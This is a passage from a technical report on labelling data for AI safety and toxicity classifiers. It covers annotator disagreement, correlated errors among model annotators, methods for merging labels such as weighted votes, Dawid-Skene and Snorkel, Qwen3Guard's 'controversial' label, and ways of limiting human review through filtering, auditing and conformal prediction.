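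A kappa of 0.78 shows that people followed the guidelines, but it doesn't measure whether the guidelines were good. Someone still has to choose between values, but policy writers now make that choice, and they may never hear from the people it affects. No policy covers every case, so annotators use their own judgement where there are gaps, and some of their biases persist even where the guidance is explicit.

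One reason to record the spread of views is that a majority vote discards disagreement. Only 23 of the 104 DICES raters were Black. If all 23 had called a conversation unsafe and everyone else had called it safe, they would have lost the vote by more than three to one, and the final label would not have shown that they disagreed.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for this kind of loss by fitting a set of rules to each demographic group's majority label and comparing it with the rules for the overall majority. Most groups had rules of their own that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. These rules explained less of the dissent among women, White raters, college graduates and Generation Z. Each was the largest group in its category, so the overall vote already resembled their views. If the developer keeps every vote, a minority's objection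 can still influence a later decision.

Keeping every vote is expensive, though. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and they mention one study that recruited 641 people but could afford to show them only 15 posts. Mistakes are also harder to find, because a rater who misread the task looks just like one with an unusual opinion, and low agreement no longer indicates poor work. A soft label or a middle category such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" preserves some of the disagreement, but somebody must still decide whether the filter blocks the message or lets it through.

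Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that the combined model flags conversations that any of these groups considers harmful. This would give everyone more refusals, and it helps only minorities who see more harm than the majority does. If a community considers its own dialect or a reclaimed slur harmless, the combined model still flags whatever the majority flags, and other groups' rules may add more flags.

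The two approaches conflict less if developers use them at different stages. They can collect many opinions on a small sample to find out where people differ, use the results to write the policy, and then label the rest of the data under it. The first stage matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people differed widely on sexually explicit language but everywhere regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. A developer can probably skip the survey for requests for help with a massacre, but it is worth paying for when the data contains jokes about religion.

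The worst choice is to ask annotators a vague question and then take a majority vote, because the resulting labels neither apply a consistent policy nor represent a range of opinion. Röttger and colleagues observe that most datasets in the field had not specified which of these two aims their labels should serve.

### Why several models are not a varied panel

Collecting labels from several models is cheap, but it may not give a developer a range of views, because models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a vote among the models in Törnberg's test would have kept their shared bias against African American Vernacular English and made it look like a consensus.

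Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and a model made an "error" when it departed from their majority. The number of effective votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

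where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. If errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine models are worth nine votes. If every model makes exactly the same errors, φ is 1 and they are worth one. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

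When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, with the same individual error rates, they would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from the human labels, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets, roughly twice as many as the models. Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the models' effective votes were only slightly higher (2.7) on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed.

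Choosing models from different companies makes a panel only somewhat more varied. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a larger gap, 0.67 against 0.53, among models that answer questions about images. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that two models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer on exam questions if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing weak annotators with the best model from each company could therefore make a panel more accurate but less varied.

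None of those three studies used safety labels, but Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, found a similar overlap among safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of 30 harmful responses that another classifier had confidently passed, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. Checking the models' confidence may not reveal these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that, on a small set of exam questions, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence.

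Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways, which probably explains some of the overlap in their errors. Even if their errors were independent, the models' votes would not represent the opinions of different groups of people. Five models may split three to two because they have different thresholds for "unsafe", and the split does not show how Black and White readers, or younger and older ones, would divide.

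To check whether a model can represent each group, Omar and colleagues suggest running their replacement test separately within every group whose views the labels should reflect. Three models failed the test among Latinx raters on DICES-350, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are biased against that group. The test is stricter where people agree more, and Aroyo and colleagues found that Latinx raters agreed with each other more than other racial groups did. To run the test, developers still need at least three human labels per item from every group.

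## How are several labels on one item merged?

A classifier usually needs one training target for each text, so a developer who has collected several labels for one must merge them. Different merging methods can produce different targets from the same labels.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a strong painkiller without a prescription. The chatbot warns that this is dangerous and illegal, then describes the kinds of website that sell it without asking questions. The labelling policy covers help with illegal activity, so the correct label is "toxic". Three people and three models label the response as follows.

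| Annotator | Label | How often the annotator is right |
|---|---|---:|
| Person A | toxic | 90% |
| Person B | toxic | 90% |
| Person C | not toxic | 70% |
| Model D | not toxic | 70% |
| Model E | not toxic | 70% |
| Model F | not toxic | 70% |

The example is invented, but the warning at the start is the kind of phrase that has misled real models.

### Counting votes

A majority vote labels the response "not toxic", by four to two. This method treats all six annotators as equally reliable and needs only their labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with eleven models, recommends majority voting partly because it is simple. The paper also cites earlier studies in which voting beat more elaborate methods when 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators labelled each item.

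Voting removes some individual errors. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura and colleagues found that merging either group's labels by vote increased agreement between models and people.

An even number of annotators can produce a tie. If Person C had chosen "toxic", the example would have split three to three. The AI-CROWD protocol breaks ties alphabetically, which rarely matters with eleven voters and two labels. With six voters, the same rule would turn every tie between "safe" and "toxic" into "safe". A developer collecting toxic examples would do better to show the ties to a person or store them as uncertain.

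### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

Persons A and B are right more often than the others, so their labels are stronger evidence. Bayes' rule gives the exact weight. Let p be the probability that an annotator is right, and assume for now that p is the same for toxic and harmless texts. The annotator labels a text "toxic" with probability p if it is toxic and 1 − p if it is harmless. A "toxic" label therefore multiplies the odds that the text is toxic by p / (1 − p), and a "not toxic" label divides them by the same amount.

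If the annotators make their mistakes independently, the developer can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each annotator contributes a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

with a plus sign for "toxic" and a minus sign for "not toxic". The text gets the label "toxic" if the sum is above zero. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided that the annotators are independent, their accuracies are known and the two labels are equally common.

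In the example, A and B each have a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and the other four each have a weight of 0.85. "Toxic" wins by 4.39 to 3.39. The difference corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73% probability that the response is toxic. An annotator who is right half the time would have a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong would have a negative weight.

The 73% assumes even starting odds, so the same six labels can lead to different verdicts in different collections. If only 7.1% of the collection were toxic, as in ToxicChat, the developer would add the logarithm of the starting odds to the sum, and the probability would fall to 17%.

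A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes an annotator makes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a version with two figures: α, the share of toxic texts the annotator flags, and β, the share of harmless texts it passes. A "toxic" label adds log(α / (1 − β)) to the sum, and a "not toxic" label adds log((1 − α) / β), which is negative for any annotator better than chance.

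Suppose models D, E and F flag only 45% of toxic texts but pass 95% of harmless ones. If half the texts are toxic, the models are still right 70% of the time. But they miss so many toxic texts that a "not toxic" label from them is weak evidence, and each one now subtracts 0.55 from the log-odds instead of 0.85. The probability that the example is toxic rises from 73% to 87%. A "toxic" label from one of these models would have added 2.20, as much as Person A's.

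The developer can estimate the accuracies by checking each annotator against items with verified labels. With a small sample, however, an annotator who gets ten out of ten right would receive an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for such cases, the estimated accuracy minus one half. In the example, it would give A and B 0.4 each and the other four 0.2 each, so the vote would be tied. This rule avoids extreme weights, but it also gives less weight to an outstanding annotator.

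### Estimating error rates without verified labels

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's error rates when no verified labels exist. *CrowdAgent* (2025), which describes a system for managing several sources of labels, sets out the two calculations at its core. For toxicity, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Guess the label of every item, usually by majority vote.
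2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out how often each annotator calls a toxic item harmless and a harmless item toxic.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is toxic, as in the weighted vote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure favors annotators who tend to agree with the rest. This is reasonable if mistakes are independent, because people who misread texts for different reasons will seldom misread the same texts.

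*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to any source of labels, including keyword rules, databases and weak classifiers as well as crowdworkers. A source can abstain on items it doesn't cover. Snorkel estimates the sources' accuracy from where they agree and disagree, then gives each item a probability that a developer can use to train a classifier.

Estimating each source's accuracy isn't always worthwhile. If most items have only one label, there is almost nothing to weigh, and if they have a great many labels from sources better than chance, a majority vote is already close to the best possible answer. Ratner and colleagues expected the largest gains in between. In five applications averaging 1.2 to 2.3 labels per item, estimating accuracies improved the labels by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points over a majority vote.

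### What happens when models share their mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes, which violates the independence assumption. If D, E and F always gave the same answer, their three labels should count as one vote. Counting them once, at the original accuracy of 70%, raises the probability that the example is toxic from 73% to 94%. Real models fall between full independence and complete agreement. At the average correlation Kohli measured, three models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

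Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time and their errors are as correlated as in Kohli's panel. By a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the share of correct models would still vary from item to item with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, however many models the developer added, so most of the models would be wrong on some texts.

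Dawid and Skene's method can fail badly here because it counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose that half of all texts are toxic and that, among the six annotators in the table, the three people err independently and the three models always agree. The models then need only one person's support to win a vote. With ties broken at random, the models match the majority label 91% of the time, and A and B only 75%. Step 2 therefore rates the models well above A and B, the two best annotators. In the next round, the models' weights are so large that they outvote all three people, and the accuracy estimates settle at about 100% for the models and 66% for A and B. The procedure then labels the painkiller response "not toxic" with near certainty.

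Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which five sources always vote together and are right half the time, while five independent sources are right 99% of the time. A method that assumes independence rates the first five as perfect and the other five as no better than chance. Snorkel therefore looks for pairs of sources that seem to depend on each other and models their votes jointly, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

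Merging labels as if annotators err independently can give the wrong answer even when each annotator's true error rates are known. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with three annotators, two of whom usually agree. For one pattern of votes, the probability of the positive label is 3.8% if the calculation accounts for this dependence and 96.8% if it assumes independence, though both calculations use the correct error rates. The pattern occurs in about 1 item in 400, so the case proves that such reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

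Kohli's tests suggest that the damage is smaller in practice, but so is the benefit of weighting. On four datasets, none of them about toxicity, Dawid and Skene's method changed the accuracy of a nine-model panel by between −1.3 and +0.8 percentage points relative to a majority vote. Weights based on verified answers raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The best single model matched or beat the vote on every dataset, and on one its accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 77.7% for the panel. A developer needs verified answers to identify the best model, but may then be better off using that model alone.

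Methods that model the dependence have done better on toxicity. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, label 4,000 online comments from a Jigsaw collection. A comment was "toxic" if at least half of its human annotators had said so. The researchers merged the models' labels in four ways:

| Merging method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Majority vote | 69% |
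| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 72% |
| Weighted vote, adjusted for correlation | 77% |
| Weighted vote with an extra term for each pair of models | 79% |

The pair terms let the rule give less weight to agreement between two models that tend to agree anyway. They are needed only when this tendency differs between toxic and harmless comments. Otherwise, adjusting the individual weights is enough. Both methods learned from 3,000 sets of model votes without using the human labels.

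The sample was deliberately difficult, since half the comments had split their human annotators, with between a quarter and three quarters calling them toxic. Accuracy would presumably be higher on ordinary comments, and the gaps between methods could be smaller. The main comparison also leaves out the best single model, which beat the panels in Kohli's tests. Kohli tried one weighting that adjusts for correlation. It recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to shared errors on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another, so a developer should check such a weighting on some verified items before relying on it.

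### Storing a probability

A developer doesn't have to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" for every item. A soft label keeps the uncertainty. If q is the stored probability that a text is toxic and f is the classifier's prediction, training tries to reduce

−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

which is lowest when f equals q. With q = 1/3, the effect is the same as showing the classifier the text six times, twice with the label "toxic" and four times with "not toxic".

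For the painkiller example, q could be 0.33, the share of annotators who said "toxic", or 0.73, the result of the weighted vote. The share describes how annotators judge the text, which suits a dataset meant to record opinion, though it is no longer a survey of people if models' votes are included. The weighted vote estimates the probability that the text breaks the policy, which is more useful for a guard model that has to enforce that policy.

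The share of annotators who chose the majority label usually understates the probability that the label is correct. For example, if toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common and six independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, five votes for "toxic" give a vote share of 83% but a 99.6% probability that the text is toxic.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy in 39 collections of human labels, including toxicity data. Vote shares understated accuracy, while Dawid and Skene's method overstated it. The gap averaged 12.0 percentage points for vote shares. A simple rescaling, fitted to items with known labels, reduced it to 10.6. Mixing in the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method before rescaling reduced it to 8.5, because the two methods err in opposite directions.

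Panels of models may need a different correction from panels of people. On 800 pairs of sentences, labeled for whether one sentence followed from the other, the gap for vote shares was 16.9 points with human annotators and 1.5 with models. The gap for Dawid and Skene's method was 6.8 points with humans and 8.9 with models. Shared mistakes would explain the contrast, because they make a lopsided vote among models weaker evidence than it looks, so the modest vote share is about right. This is one small dataset on a different subject, but the result is a reason not to reuse a correction fitted to people on panels of models.

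### Learning whom to trust on each text

The methods described so far give each annotator fixed weights or error rates. But a person who knows drug slang may label texts about painkillers reliably and texts about computer crime poorly, and a model may be accurate except when a response contains a warning. Cheng and colleagues designed a method that learns a separate set of weights for each text.

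They used the security company's 6,941 questions and 28,194 responses, each labeled by three people and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2). For each task, 1,000 of the training items also had verified labels, and about 2,000 separate items were used for testing.

The method trains two small language models together, a toxicity classifier and a weighting model. For each text, the weighting model divides a total weight of 1 among the six annotators. Adding up the weights of the annotators who chose each label gives a soft label. If the weighting model gave A and B 0.3 each for the painkiller response and the other four 0.1 each, the soft label would be 0.6 toxic.

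Verified items teach the weighting model which annotators to trust. The researchers sorted the items into groups by combining 15 automatically detected topics with the correct label, so that toxic responses about gambling, for example, could form one group. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The weighting model produces soft labels for a batch of ordinary training items.
2. The program makes a trial update to the classifier, using those soft labels.
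3. It tests the trial version on verified items and finds the group with the highest average error.
4. It adjusts the weighting model in the direction that would have reduced the error in that group.
5. It discards the trial update and updates the classifier for real, using the improved soft labels.

Let θ be the classifier's parameters and w the weighting model's. L is the classifier's error on the soft labels, and R is its error on the worst group of verified items. The trial update is θ′ = θ − μ∇L(θ; w), and the weighting model then changes to w − α∇R(θ′). The constants μ and α set the size of each step.

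The procedure has two levels because the classifier learns from the soft labels, while the weighting model learns from how those labels affect the classifier. Focusing on the worst group matters because ordinary training can produce a classifier that does well on average by relying on a shortcut. In the company's data, 82% of the non-toxic responses contained "I cannot" and 81% contained "I'm sorry". A classifier could learn to treat these phrases as proof of safety and then fail on toxic responses that include them. Those failures are more likely to show up in the error for a single group than in the average error.

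The results in the table are percentages. "Average" is the mean accuracy across groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

| Labels used for training | Questions: average | Questions: worst group | Responses: average | Responses: worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only items with six matching labels | 30.6 | 12.9 | 79.7 | 61.3 |
| Majority vote | 73.8 | 66.6 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Vote weighted by annotator quality | 73.9 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 64.0 |
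| Snorkel | 68.7 | 47.5 | 80.5 | 64.9 |
| Vote shares as soft labels | 74.8 | 67.7 | 85.5 | 62.6 |
| Verified items only, with worst-group protection | 65.3 | 54.1 | 85.0 | 67.1 |
| Learned weights for each text | 78.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 | 77.8 |

Learned weights scored highest in every column, but a much simpler change produced about 60% of the improvement in average accuracy over majority vote on responses. Keeping the vote shares instead of reducing them to one label raised that average from 79.2% to 85.5%. This barely improved accuracy on the worst group, where most of the gain came from the rest of the method. A variant that concentrated on the hardest examples, without using the groups, reached only 68.3% on the worst group of responses.

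Discarding every item on which the annotators disagreed worked very badly for questions. Six annotators choosing among 15 categories rarely all agree. Training took about a tenth as long as with the full set, which suggests that this method discarded roughly nine in ten questions. The remaining questions would also have been the easy ones.

### Model labels helped on questions and hurt on responses

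Classifiers trained on the models' labels generally did better on questions and worse on responses than classifiers trained on people's labels. A likely explanation is that the prompt for labeling responses, unlike the one for questions, left out the policy.

On responses, the simpler methods were much less accurate with all six annotators, three people and three models, than with the three people alone. A majority vote is especially vulnerable because when all three models make the same mistake, the wrong label wins if just one person agrees with it, as in the painkiller example. With learned weights, adding the models' labels raised accuracy. Extra labels can therefore be harmful unless the developer has some way to find out when to ignore them.

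The verified items provide that information, and they were useful even without the other labels. Training on 1,000 verified responses with worst-group protection gave an average accuracy of 85.0%. Training on the majority vote of all six annotators, which used about 169,000 individual labels, gave 79.2%, or 79.8% with the same protection. On questions, the majority vote with protection did better, at 74.9% compared with 65.3% for the verified items. The 1,000 verified questions averaged only 67 for each of the 15 categories, which was probably too few to learn from.

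These results make the comparison between merging methods less fair than it looks. The learned weights depend on 1,000 correct answers that the plain vote and Snorkel did not use, and the extra information unsurprisingly helped. A better test would have given the verified items to every method, for instance by training a classifier on the majority vote and then training it further on the 1,000 verified items. Cheng and colleagues compared their method with training on each set of labels separately, but not with that combination.

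The scores for the worst group are also based on few items. If each of the 15 topics includes both toxic and non-toxic responses, there are 30 groups, averaging 67 test responses each. The 15-point lead over vote shares on the worst group of responses is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 1.8-point lead on questions could be due to chance.

A further experiment used HateXplain, a public collection of social media posts, for which the researchers gathered new labels from the same three models. Learned weights reached an average of 79.2%, compared with 71.4% for majority vote. But the reference labels were the majority vote of the three human annotators, whose labels were also part of the training data. Counting only the human votes would therefore have reproduced the reference labels exactly. The experiment shows that the method can learn to discount unhelpful annotators, though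 it is weak evidence that the method finds the correct label when people are wrong.

The method can't correct an error that all six annotators share, because its soft label is always a mixture of their labels. Claude 2's labels were also markedly worse than the others', which gave an advantage to any method that could ignore them. The annotators are out of date, and current models given a written definition of toxicity would supply better labels, so the 10.6-point gain over majority vote on responses may not hold with them. However, plain voting also came last in Balasubramanian and colleagues' test with models from 2025.

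### Qwen3Guard and the "controversial" label

For Qwen3Guard, Qwen Team had to merge labels at the scale of more than 1.19 million prompts and responses. They had several Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, label the items that had no labels yet, and merged the results by voting. They used a small set of human-labelled samples as a reference for the vote on safety, but don't explain how. For the category of harm and for refusals, they took the most common label.

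The merged safety labels had an F1 score above 0.9 on validation data labelled by people. A score of 0.9 could mean, for example, that the vote misses one unsafe item in ten and that one in ten of its "unsafe" labels is wrong. That is good for labels produced at this scale. But all the voters came from one family of models, so they probably shared more mistakes than a mixed panel would, and voting can't remove shared mistakes. Qwen Team don't say whether the validation data were separate from the samples that guided the vote. If they were the same, the score is probably somewhat too high.

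The team then used disagreement between classifiers to create a third label, "controversial". They split the data in half and trained two classifiers on the first half, one strict and one loose, by giving each a different mixture of safe and unsafe examples. (The report is inconsistent about which mixture produced which classifier.) Both classifiers labelled the second half, and the items they disagreed on were given the new label. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that no classifier labelled items it had been trained on.

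If the strict classifier labeled the painkiller response unsafe and the loose one labeled it safe, the response would become "controversial", whatever the three people had said. The "controversial" label therefore marks texts near a trained classifier's boundary, which may not be the texts that human readers disagree about. It also doesn't record how many people objected or who they were.

After adding the third label, the team split the data again and used Qwen3-32B to help correct the remaining errors. Models trained on one half revised the labels in the other. This can remove inconsistent labels, but mistakes that the Qwen models make consistently would probably remain.

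The third label, "controversial", is useful because it lets developers decide later whether to count those prompts as safe or unsafe. The better setting depends on whose policy the developer wants to match. On the prompts in Aegis, a safety dataset, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 score of 90.8 when controversial prompts count as unsafe and 76.3 when they count as safe. On Openai's moderation dataset, it scores 68.3 when they count as unsafe and 80.7 when they count as safe. Qwen Team's published averages use the higher-scoring setting for each benchmark, but a developer with a single policy has to use the same setting throughout.

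## How can the work be divided so that people label fewer items?

To reduce the number of texts people label, a developer has to accept the model's judgement on some texts without human review. Merging labels from three people and three models can improve each label, but people still have to read every text. To save work, the model can discard texts that look harmless, label everything while people audit a sample, select texts for people to read, or make part of the judgement on each text.

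### Discarding the clearly safe prompts

Most prompts in ToxicChat are harmless, so Lin and colleagues looked for a way to avoid reading all of them. They ran Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool on the 720 labelled prompts from their trial. No cutoff on either tool's score separated toxic prompts from harmless ones well, but prompts with higher scores were more often toxic, and those with the lowest scores hardly ever were. A tool that misses most toxic prompts at its normal setting can therefore still help find harmless ones.

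The researchers sorted the prompts into bins by score, then calculated how much of the data each tool could take over if they tolerated a certain share of toxic prompts in every bin.

| Toxic share tolerated in each bin | Left to OpenAI's tool | Left to Perspective |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 40% | 61% |
| 5% | 72% | 76% |
| 10% | 91% | 78% |

The higher tolerances are loose because only about 7% of the trial prompts were toxic, so a bin that is 5% toxic is nearly as toxic as the whole collection. Lin and colleagues chose Perspective with a tolerance of 1%. This meant treating every prompt with a score below about 0.037 as safe, although Perspective's recommended cutoff for calling a text toxic is 0.7.

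In the first stage of data collection, this rule removed 4,668 of 7,599 prompts, or 61%. People labelled the other 2,931. Two researchers read each prompt, and the team discussed any disagreements. Lin and colleagues later labelled another 2,756 prompts by hand to enlarge the test set, so the rule removed about 45% of the prompts over the whole project.

The filter also removes some toxic prompts. In the trial, 1 of the 48 toxic prompts fell below the cutoff, a miss rate of 2.1%. Forty-eight prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 11.1%. If 7.1% of the 7,599 prompts in the first stage were toxic, or about 540, the filter would have removed about 11 of them at the trial's miss rate and about 60 at the top of the interval. Both figures may be too low, because the researchers chose the cutoff by looking at the same 720 prompts they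 used to measure the miss rate.

Sixty missed prompts would be only 1.3% of those discarded, so almost all of the filter's "safe" labels would be correct. But the filter can discard politely worded requests for dangerous help, which can get very low Perspective scores because nothing in them looks like abuse. A guard model needs these examples. The loss can't be seen in the benchmark results, because Lin and colleagues scored classifiers only on prompts that people had labelled.

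### Labelling everything and auditing a sample

For WildGuard, models wrote most of the texts and labelled many of them. Rao and colleagues generated harmful prompts in 13 categories and harmless prompts that resembled them, then rewrote some of both as jailbreaks. They sent prompts to a group of chatbots with an added instruction to either refuse or comply, so each response had an intended label before anyone read it.

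Chatbots don't always follow such instructions, so GPT-4 labelled the results for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. If a label differed from the intended one, the team moved the item to the correct group. To check GPT-4's labels, they collected votes from human annotators on a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 matched the human vote on 92% of the items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

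The finished training set has 86,759 items, and the audit covers only some of them.

| Source | Items | Origin of the labels |
|---|---:|---|
| Synthetic prompts with responses | 35,642 | GPT-4, checked by the audit |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 | Probably the intended label, perhaps with a check by GPT-4 |
| Difficult responses written by GPT-4, and related prompts | 3,501 | Probably the intended label |
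| Prompts from real conversations | 1,888 | OpenAI's moderation tool |
| Prompts written by people | 9,491 | Existing safety datasets |

Rao and colleagues don't explicitly say how they labelled the standalone synthetic prompts or the difficult responses, so the entries for these are based on the most likely reading. On that reading, the audit clearly applies to about 41% of the training set.

The team thought the remaining sources didn't need an audit, which is questionable for the real conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool had missed most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. If it missed as large a share here, and a similar share of the traffic was toxic, about 60 of the 944 real prompts labelled harmless would be harmful. These prompts are a tiny part of the dataset, but they are among its few examples of what users actually type.

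The 82% agreement on response harm has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If that rate holds for all 35,642 pairs, GPT-4's label differs from the likely human vote on about 6,400 of them. Some of those differences won't be GPT-4's mistakes, because people often disagree about response harm and three other annotators might have voted differently. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether GPT-4 mostly missed harm or mostly flagged harmless responses, which a developer would want to know before training a filter.

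An audit estimates how many labels are wrong, but it identifies only the errors in the sample. The rest stay in the dataset unless the developer changes the labelling prompt and reruns the model, which is much cheaper than asking people to start over. Auditing also takes far less human work than labelling every item, since annotators read 500 items to check the labels on a set of about 35,000.

The team also had people study a classifier's mistakes. They trained an early version of their guard and found that many of its mistakes on refusals involved answers that complied but included warnings or caveats. They then had GPT-4 write more responses of that kind. Reading a small number of errors can improve thousands of training examples if the errors have a common cause.

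### Choosing the texts that people read

Most labels in a random audit are correct. If a developer could predict which labels were wrong, people could check those instead.

The usual approach is to pick texts on which the model is uncertain. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM did this for a family of guard models. Three people labelled each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs, and the team trained an early guard model on the results. They then ran this model on 11,000 more pairs and sorted them by the larger of the probabilities it gave to "safe" and "unsafe", from lowest to highest, so that pairs near 50% came first. From this list they chose 1,000 pairs for people to label.

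The guard had classified only 409 of the 11,000 responses as unsafe. To keep the labels balanced, the team selected 400 of these and 600 that the guard had classified as safe. People therefore reviewed nearly all the responses classified as unsafe, so selecting by uncertainty made little difference there. Among the responses classified as safe, they reviewed only the least certain 6% or so, which left out any harmful response that the guard had classified as safe with high confidence.

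The guard's confident mistakes did limited damage here, because the guard only selected the pairs and people supplied the labels. Each mistake left a useful example out of the dataset but didn't add a wrong label. The risk is greater when the texts that people skip keep the model's label.

Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, labelled a dataset of 124,757 conversations in this way. The conversations were between people on GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate on software. A conversation counted as toxic if it contained language, such as insults or mockery, that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome, but harsh criticism of code could be acceptable. These conversations pose a similar problem to chatbot conversations because toxicity is rare and often indirect.

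The researchers used a small model, Ministral, to label each conversation and, in the same reply, score it from 0 to 10 on eight features, including escalation, subtle criticism and signs of agreement. A second program, the validator, used these scores to predict whether the label was wrong. The researchers trained the validator on 898 human-labeled conversations. It relied most on escalation and subtle criticism, which suggests that Ministral had more trouble labeling subtle or escalating arguments than open insults.

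In tests on those 898 conversations, the validator flagged 80 and caught 69% of the errors. Flagging the labels in which the model expressed low confidence caught 14%. These percentages exaggerate the validator's advantage because the confidence scores came from a separate prompt. The published rates imply that this prompt produced 42 errors, compared with 78 for the prompt used with the validator. After people had corrected the flagged items, 36 errors would remain with the confidence scores and 24 with the validator, but people would have read 15 conversations with the confidence scores and 80 with the validator. Part of the validator's advantage therefore comes from having more errors to find and more human reading.

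The validator flagged 1,874 conversations, or 1.5% of the full dataset. Two of the researchers reviewed them in about 16 person-hours, or roughly half a minute per conversation. They changed 155 labels to toxic and 14 to non-toxic. The reviewers could see Ministral's label and explanation, which may have made them less likely to disagree with the label.

The researchers then checked what the validator had missed by reading a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations. Ministral had mislabelled 4 of the 4,800 it marked non-toxic and 7 of the 200 it marked toxic. From these results, they estimated that 129 errors remained in the dataset, for an accuracy of 99.90%.

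Accuracy is a poor measure here because toxic conversations are so rare. The published figures imply that about 102 of the 129 remaining errors are toxic conversations labelled non-toxic. If so, Ministral alone found about 75% of the toxic conversations, and human review raised this to about 90%, a substantial gain for two days' work. But the 90% estimate depends on only four missed cases, and its confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%.

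### Why confident errors escape

A classifier's probability shows how far a text is from its learned boundary between safe and unsafe. If the boundary is in the wrong place, a text can be far from it and still have the wrong label. For instance, a model misled by an opening apology may give a harmful answer a 98% probability of being safe. A person who reviews only uncertain labels will never see this answer.

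Asking a second model doesn't reliably solve the problem, because models share many of their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues flagged the 87 of 898 conversations on which Ministral and a Qwen model disagreed, but these included only 4 of the 78 errors. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) cites such correlated errors as a reason to correct model-based estimates with a limited number of human labels.

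Unlike the other two methods, the validator learned from known mistakes, so it can catch an error that the model made with full confidence if similar errors appeared in its training examples. It may still miss new kinds of mistake. The surest way to find these is to read a random sample of the unflagged texts, because confident errors are as likely to be picked as any other text. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) uses random checks by experts to control the error rate among unreviewed items. The paper applies the method to types of biological cell, so how well it would work for toxicity is not yet known.

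### What conformal prediction adds

A developer who sends uncertain texts to people has to decide how uncertain is uncertain enough. The model's own probabilities are an unreliable guide, because a model that reports 90% confidence may be right only 75% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the cutoff using texts whose correct labels are known. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, tested it on online comments. In its basic form, it works like this:

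1. Train a toxicity classifier and set aside some labelled comments for calibration.
2. For each calibration comment, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
3. Find the value q that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
4. For a new comment, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.
5. If both "toxic" and "not toxic" remain, send the comment to a person. If only one remains, accept it.

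If q is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 30% to remain. A comment with a 40% probability of being toxic keeps both labels and goes to a person. One with a 10% probability keeps only "not toxic", and nobody reviews it.

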